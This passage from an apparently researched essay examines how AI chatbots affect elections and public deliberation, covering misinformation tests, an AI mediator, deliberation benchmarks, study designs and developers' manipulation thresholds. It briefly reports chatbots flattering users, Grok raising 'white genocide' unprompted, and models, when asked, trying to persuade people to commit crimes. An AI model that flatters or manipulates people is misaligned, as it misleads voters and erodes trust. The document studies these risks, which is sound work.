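Chatbots are better at rejecting well-known falsehoods. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center tested six chatbots with claims about rigged voting machines, mass fraud and voting by noncitizens. The researchers based their questions on the biographies and social media posts of real election deniers to make them realistic, and kept pressing when a chatbot disagreed. The chatbots often praised the user's patriotism and then explained why the claim was false. Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that he had expected them to give in because they tend to flatter users.

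All six chatbots rejected every conspiracy theory, but half of their answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. For example, Claude correctly rejected the claim that someone could rig an election by bribing a single election worker. But it also said that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires, according to Ahmed. A suspicious reader who found that mistake might dismiss the whole answer. Some of the bad citations linked to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down, so those errors weren't entirely the chatbots' fault.

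When the researchers showed the same chatbots AI-generated images of election fraud, most failed to recognise them as fake, even when they had made the images themselves. Some credited a fake to a real photographer or linked it to a real event. A voter who used a chatbot to check such a picture could become more convinced that it was genuine.

Since 2 August 2026, a California law has required AI companies to put a hidden digital label in the images their tools generate. Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, found that most chatbots did not look for these labels. Google's Gemini did, and it got better at spotting AI-generated images. It also told users that the label was only one piece of evidence. That caution is sensible because an image without a label can still be fake. Companies could partly fix this problem by adopting labels that all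 their products can read.

Recent falsehoods can also be harder for chatbots to handle than old ones, because there may be little reliable information to find. On 20 October 2026, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Texas Senate candidate, of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims. But in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters asked several chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled in June, and all of them corrected the question. Fact-checkers had already investigated that claim, which may explain the difference.

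### Finding a statement that a group accepts

Accurate beliefs don't guarantee agreement, since people who accept the same facts can still want different things. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator on small groups of people in Britain. The mediator, which Google DeepMind built, works in five steps:

1. Each member of the group privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
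2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings, as in an election with ranked ballots, and shows the group the winner.
5. Members criticise the statement, and the system uses their criticisms to draft and select a revised one.

The ranking in step four doesn't protect minorities by itself. If the system predicts that three of five members will rank the same draft first, that draft wins even if the other two hate it. Minorities have more influence through their written opinions and their criticisms in step five. Tessler and colleagues found that successful statements included dissenting views while still respecting the majority view.

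More than 5,700 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants' views also tended to move closer together. An online citizens' assembly whose members were representative of the British population produced similar results.

The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the experiments don't show that the AI would do better than a professional mediator. The system doesn't check facts, so a group that shares a false belief could agree on a false statement. The agreements also had no practical consequences, and people may find it easier to endorse a balanced paragraph about taxes than to accept a higher tax bill.

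Whoever runs such a mediator also has an unusual opportunity to manipulate the group. If two drafts would be equally popular but one favours the operator's policy, the operator could always select that one, and members would see only a reasonable statement that most of them liked. Publishing all the drafts and the predicted rankings would make this easier to detect.

### Comparing chatbots with citizens' deliberation

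In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing papers, have them discuss an issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the resulting changes of opinion as a standard for judging a chatbot's influence. People who disagree about which opinions are right might still agree that deliberation of this kind is a fair way to change one's mind.

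Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six chatbots. Most participants discussed proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, which covered taxes, benefits, elections, energy and the behaviour of chatbots. These conversations averaged ten minutes, and the chatbots had no instructions to persuade. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support in the chatbot conversations. The researchers found no sign of this pattern among people who chatted about travel instead.

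That is encouraging, because it suggests that chatbots tend to influence people in much the same direction as balanced information and discussion. But the briefing papers and the chatbots may also share a slant, since the chatbots learned from the kinds of sources that experts write, and their agreement would then be weaker evidence that either is right. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that no way of choosing information can be entirely free of bias.

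The chatbots did not reproduce the most valuable effect of deliberation, which is to bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. In the deliberative polls, the average gap between the two parties shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After the chatbot conversations, the gap was practically unchanged and opinions overall were slightly more spread out, though the difference in spread from the control group could have been due to chance.

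Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this. Another possibility is that people moderate their views because they meet someone on the other side who turns out to be reasonable, which can't happen in a private chat with a chatbot. If so, AI would strengthen loser's consent more by helping opponents talk to each other than by talking to each separately.

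### Relying on AI for political judgment

A tool can help people reach better answers while leaving them less able to reason without it. Good evidence of this comes from mathematics rather than politics. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students. Those given an ordinary chatbot for practice problems scored 48% higher on the practice than students without AI, but 17% lower on an exam taken without the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

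Unlike students in a maths exam, citizens can still use a chatbot on polling day. But they also need to judge whether it is reliable, which may be harder for someone who has stopped practising.

People may adopt an AI's judgment without noticing. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested text favouring one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers in a later survey. Similarly, a resident who uses a chatbot to write to an official could send, and partly come to believe, an argument that began with the chatbot.

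Few people yet rely heavily on AI for political choices. CSIS's *Will LLMs Help or Hinder the Democratic Process?* cites a British survey in which 4.5% of respondents had used a chatbot to help decide how to vote, though 14.1% said they would be open to it.

Asking a second chatbot provides less protection than it seems to, because both may rely on the same bad source. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) note in *Position* that people tend to treat related sources as independent, and so become too confident. Hewitt and colleagues found no clear differences in how their six chatbots influenced people, although users liked some much more than others. The chatbots may have given equally good information, or they may have shared the same errors, which a majority vote would not correct.

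### Have these tools changed a public decision?

None of these experiments was part of a real public decision. AI has helped officials read public comments, as in Fort Collins, but that doesn't show that AI changed their decisions.

Taiwan comes closest to a positive example. In March 2024 its digital ministry invited people by text message to discuss online scams, many of which used fake videos of celebrities. About 450 citizens met in small groups on a video platform whose software helped run the discussions. They strongly supported making online platforms verify who was paying for advertisements, and in July parliament passed a law requiring this. The ministry was already looking for ways to stop the scams, so the law might have passed anyway. Random selection of participants and human discussion also probably contributed more than the AI.

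Enríquez and colleagues argue that AI could extend deliberation from a few hundred people to many thousands, because software can summarise contributions and moderate discussions at little extra cost per person. They also warn that AI summaries often underrepresent minority views, and recommend keeping language models separate from formal decisions. A government could test the idea by randomly assigning similar local decisions to ordinary consultation or AI-assisted deliberation, then comparing what officials decided and whether the people who lost accepted the result.

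## Results that would tell the two sides apart

Both sides can explain most of the evidence so far. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted a hypothetical vote by about one percentage point. A sceptic can call that negligible, while someone worried about manipulation can answer that one point decides close elections and that eight weeks is a short time. To settle the matter, each side has to make predictions that could turn out wrong.

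| Observation | The case for harm predicts | The case for resilience predicts | Has anyone measured it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a slanted chatbot over months of use | It grows as trust and exposure build up | It stays small or fades between conversations | For eight weeks, with no sign of growth |
| Rival chatbots arguing opposite sides | The two camps move further apart | The effects cancel, or the camps move closer | Not over time, though one corrective chat more than reversed a misleading one |
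| Polarisation where chatbot use grows fastest | It rises faster than elsewhere | It follows earlier trends | Only in what people post online |
| Losers' acceptance of election results | It falls most where use grows fastest | It depends on politicians and close results, not on chatbots | No |
| Compliance with instructions in an emergency | It is lower where people rely on chatbots | It is the same, or higher because chatbots pass on good advice | No |
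| Speed of agencies as AI-written input grows | Delays keep getting longer | Delays shrink as agencies adapt | Partly, in a collection of surges that has no comparison group |
| Content of agencies' decisions | They follow whichever side sends more messages | They follow the evidence and the law | No, though there are a few disputed cases |

Manipulation could either divide a society or unite it behind one persuader, so anyone predicting its effect on polarisation needs to state in advance which outcome they expect in which places. A fair prediction would be wider division where many persuaders compete, and unusual agreement with the government where it controls what chatbots say. Places with government-controlled chatbots may matter more than American research suggests. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which analysed public collections of chatbot conversations, found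 that politics made up a larger share of conversations in countries with more restricted media and internet.

Results also depend on which kind of polarisation researchers measure. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) compared political discussion on an online platform before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, using 2021 as a guide to normal seasonal changes. The positions people expressed became more polarised, but their emotional tone became more moderate. The launch came three weeks after the midterm elections, so the researchers repeated the analysis with false launch dates to check whether other events could explain the change. They interpret the result as a change in what people posted, not in what they believed.

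### How many people a study needs

A study with too few participants can easily miss a real effect. Researchers often aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists.

Suppose voters are almost evenly split and a chatbot raises support for a proposal by one point. With *n* people in each of two groups, the measured difference has a standard error, or typical chance variation, of about √(0.5/*n*). For 80% power at the usual level of statistical significance, the true effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for power). The number of people needed in each group is therefore:

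*n* = 0.5 × (2.8 ÷ 0.01)² = 39,200

The study would need 9,800 people per group to detect a two-point effect and 156,800 to detect a half-point effect. The average effect would be half a point if the chatbot moved people by one point but reached only half of those assigned to it.

Researchers can reduce these numbers by adjusting for what people thought beforehand. Velez and colleagues had 2,566 people in their final comparison and a standard error of 1.36 points. Based on those figures, a study would need about 18,600 people per group to detect a one-point effect. Their confidence interval ran from a fall of 1.6 points to a rise of 3.7, which rules out a ten-point effect but not one of two or three points.

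A true one-point effect would be statistically significant only about 11% of the time in a study that precise. For someone who thought a one-point effect and no effect equally likely, a non-significant result should therefore lower the estimated chance that the effect exists only from 50% to about 48%. A non-significant result from a study with 80% power should lower it to about 17%.

Recruiting enough people for such a study would be harder than paying for it. Paying 78,400 participants up to $32 each would cost at most about $2.5 million. But Velez and colleagues emailed almost five million voters to get 3,160 participants, and at that rate researchers would have to invite roughly 120 million people. An AI company with hundreds of millions of users could find enough volunteers much more easily.

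### Longer experiments with both sides present

Running the stealth experiment for a year would be the most direct test of whether effects grow. It would also give the chatbot more chances to argue. Velez and colleagues estimate that without the economics stories and suggested topics they added, reaching the same share of participants would have taken 11 more weeks. The effect was larger among people who had used the chatbot most before the persuasion began, though most differences between subgroups could have been chance. If influence depends on familiarity, the gap between heavy and light users should widen over the year.

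Researchers could test whether opposing AIs cancel out each other's influence by giving some people a chatbot that argues for a policy, others one that argues against it, and others both. A fourth group could choose between the two, since people outside experiments choose their own sources. Researchers would have to report how far apart people's views ended up as well as the average view.

Researchers could pay for chatbot subscriptions for everyone in randomly chosen towns, without instructing the chatbots to persuade anybody. After the next local election, they could ask people who voted for losing candidates whether they accepted the result, and compare their answers with those in other towns. This design would capture the influence of friends and neighbours, which the 2020 Facebook studies missed.

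If acceptance varies between towns with a standard deviation of three points for reasons unrelated to AI, this study would need about 140 towns with subscriptions and 140 without to detect a one-point effect, however many residents the researchers interviewed in each. The subscriptions also might not increase use by much, because free chatbots are available everywhere.

### Instruction changes, outages and bans

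Researchers can also learn from changes they didn't arrange. When Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in May 2025, a team already surveying chatbot users every week could have compared Grok's users with users of other chatbots. Suppose belief in the claim had risen from 20% to 24% among Grok users and from 20% to 23% among the others. News coverage might explain the three-point rise common to both groups, and the remaining point would be attributed to Grok. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that belief would have changed by the same amount in both groups if Grok hadn't changed. Researchers can check whether belief followed the same trend in both groups in earlier months, but only if the surveys began before the change.

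**Outages** can show how much an activity depends on a chatbot, though they are usually too short to change anyone's politics. If the number of comments to government agencies falls by a third whenever ChatGPT is down, people are probably using it for many of them. Some will wait until it works again, so researchers should also look for a surge afterwards.

**Bans** last longer but are easy to evade. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after an order from the data protection authority. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the coding site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, as more people used tools to get around the block. A month is also a short time for polarisation to change. Countries that block foreign chatbots for years, such as China, usually control other media too,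 so they are hard to compare with countries that don't.

**Uneven adoption** offers more scope for a test. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Comparing those countries directly would mostly compare rich places with poor ones. A better study would follow regions within one country as chatbot use grows, as researchers did with mobile internet. It would need something that speeds up adoption in some regions for reasons unrelated to politics. For example, the Indian phone company Airtel gave its customers a free year of the AI search service Perplexity in 2025, and Airtel's market share varies between districts.

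The same regional data could help researchers study how people respond to emergencies. After an evacuation order, they could use anonymised phone locations to compare how many people left neighbourhoods with similar flood risks and incomes but different levels of chatbot use. Chatbot users might also be younger or trust the government less, so the comparison would have to allow for that. But it would measure what people did, which matters more here than what they said in a survey they would do.

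If public agencies introduced email confirmation for commenters at different times, researchers could test whether it sped up or changed the agencies' decisions. Comparing the number of messages with the length of delays would be misleading, because controversial proposals attract more messages and take longer anyway. An agency could also run an experiment by giving some officials a summary of the arguments and others the same summary plus the number of messages on each side. If the two groups' recommendations differed, the numbers would be influencing them.

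### Audits and usage data

In a standing audit, auditors ask chatbots the same questions at regular intervals. They should fix the questions and the scoring in advance, and ask each question several times per round because answers vary. If a chatbot's answers suddenly became more favourable to one party, survey researchers would know when to look for a change in its users' opinions.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, shows the value of repeating a test. In the original test, many models, when asked, tried to persuade people of extreme things, such as that they should commit a crime. When the researchers tested newer models, GPT and Claude had improved but Gemini had got worse. These tests measure whether a model will try to persuade people, not whether it succeeds. They can also miss personalised answers, since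 a chatbot that remembers a user may tell that user something it would not tell a new test account. Volunteers could help researchers find such answers by donating their real conversations.

Companies could publish much more useful records than they do now, such as how many people discuss an election with a chatbot, how often they come back, and whether the chatbot argues for one side. Public collections of conversations aren't random samples of users, so they can't replace these records. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, 89.5% of users' political messages involved looking for information, writing or processing documents. That suggests most people want practical help, but people who share their conversations may not be typical.

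A company could give a new feature, such as longer memory, to randomly chosen users first. Outside researchers could then survey users with and without it. The researchers should control the analysis and have the right to publish it, because the company has an interest in the result.

### Measuring resilience before a crisis

The claim that societies are resilient can't be tested if observers call a society resilient only because it survived. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose assessing countries beforehand, using indicators in three categories. They worked out examples for cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks, but not for manipulation. The last column suggests what an extension to manipulation might include.

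| Category | What it covers | Examples for cyberattacks | Possible indicators for manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Background conditions that make a society easier to harm | Reliance on digital services | Share of people who get political information from a single chatbot |
| Coping capacity | Resources for responding to a shock and recovering from it | Incident response teams and available specialists | Hours an election authority needs to confirm or deny a recording |
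| Adaptive capacity | Policies that reduce or prepare for the risk over years | Training and security standards | Standing audits and checks on the identity of commenters |

Some of the vulnerability indicators, such as tax revenue as a share of the economy, the government's control of its territory and the impartiality of public services, apply to any threat. These come close to measuring a government's ability to carry out its decisions.

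Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia but did not give it an overall score. They had no agreed standard of adequate resilience and no scores for other countries, so they couldn't tell whether Australia was doing well enough. Much of their data came from rankings, which show only who is ahead of whom. Nobody knows how much weight each indicator should have, and observers may disagree about what counts as success. For example, Romania's annulled election could be seen as an institution responding to a threat or making it worse.

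The framework would be more convincing if its scores predicted which countries manipulation harms most. Researchers could score several dozen countries before their elections, then check whether similar amounts of manipulation did more harm in the countries with low scores. If not, the indicators would be measuring the wrong things.

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapts the framework to companies that deploy AI agents and tries it on Microsoft's public documents. In their version, a company adds to society's vulnerability when its product spreads, because more people are exposed if the product fails, so a chatbot used by half a country makes that country more vulnerable even if its answers are currently fair. The company can add to coping capacity by helping users notice failures, and to adaptive capacity by testing for dangers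 and restricting risky uses. Public documents are limited evidence, since a company may not follow its stated policies. Simons and colleagues acknowledge the objection that talk of resilience can shift responsibility from companies to the people who have to cope with their products.

### What developers and regulators test for

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for manipulation, which a model reaches if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. The framework calls this threshold exploratory, and the definition doesn't specify how large a change counts as substantial. The framework recommends only moderate protection against theft of such a model, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself,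 but sceptics have yet to measure the resilience this reasoning relies on.

Google DeepMind (2026) tests how close a model is to the threshold by running randomised studies that compare people who talk to the model with people who use no AI. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists damage to democracy among the possible harms of manipulation. It found that Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the no-AI comparison but not significantly more effective than earlier models. In August 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reported some influence in one-on-one conversations, but too little to trigger a closer assessment. It also warned that tests may not reveal everything a model can do.

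OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It said it would instead rely on rules for its models' behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue.

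OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which explains how the company meets European and Californian rules, returns to manipulation, listing election interference and campaigns to manipulate public opinion as risks. It defines three levels of danger for cyberattacks but none for manipulation, and it suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing before release. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, a criterion that would not cover a gradual decline in losers' willingness to accept election results.

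OpenAI's argument is reasonable, because influence depends heavily on how many people a model reaches, and a test before release can't measure that. But monitoring customers would not reveal a slant in the model's own answers, so a company that only tests before release or only monitors customers will miss part of the problem.

The European code of practice requires companies to assess harmful manipulation but lets them set their own criteria for acceptable risk. That helps to explain why Google DeepMind has a threshold and OpenAI doesn't. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes an assessment of harmful manipulation, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter applies only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models, so a campaign that builds a persuasive chatbot from a smaller, freely available model could fall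 outside it.

### What should change each side's mind

People who expect serious harm should become less worried if year-long experiments with tens of thousands of participants find effects well below one point, and if people with access to rival chatbots end up disagreeing no more than anyone else. They should lower their estimates further if losers' acceptance of elections changes in the same way in regions where chatbot use grows quickly as in regions where it grows slowly. The concerns about flooded agencies and about a government that controls the only chatbot would remain, and they need separate tests.

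Sceptics should change their minds if the effect of a slanted chatbot keeps growing month after month, or if a change in a provider's instructions to its chatbot shifts users' opinions by several points on a subject they often discuss. They should also change their minds if acceptance of election results begins to fall faster in high-use regions than elsewhere only after chatbot use takes off there. One such finding might be a fluke or have a local explanation, but the same pattern in several countries would be hard to dismiss.

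Some results should hardly change either side's view. Another experiment in which one conversation changes opinions by ten points would add little, because sceptics already accept that this happens. Another study finding that fakes are rare or clumsy would do little to reassure people who worry about private conversations. A correlation between national chatbot use and distrust would have too many other possible explanations.

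Good answers could take years. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people unprotected. Regular surveys of chatbot users and published usage data avoid much of this dilemma, because they are useful whichever side is right. They are also urgent, because once a chatbot's instructions change, it is too late to survey people from before the change.
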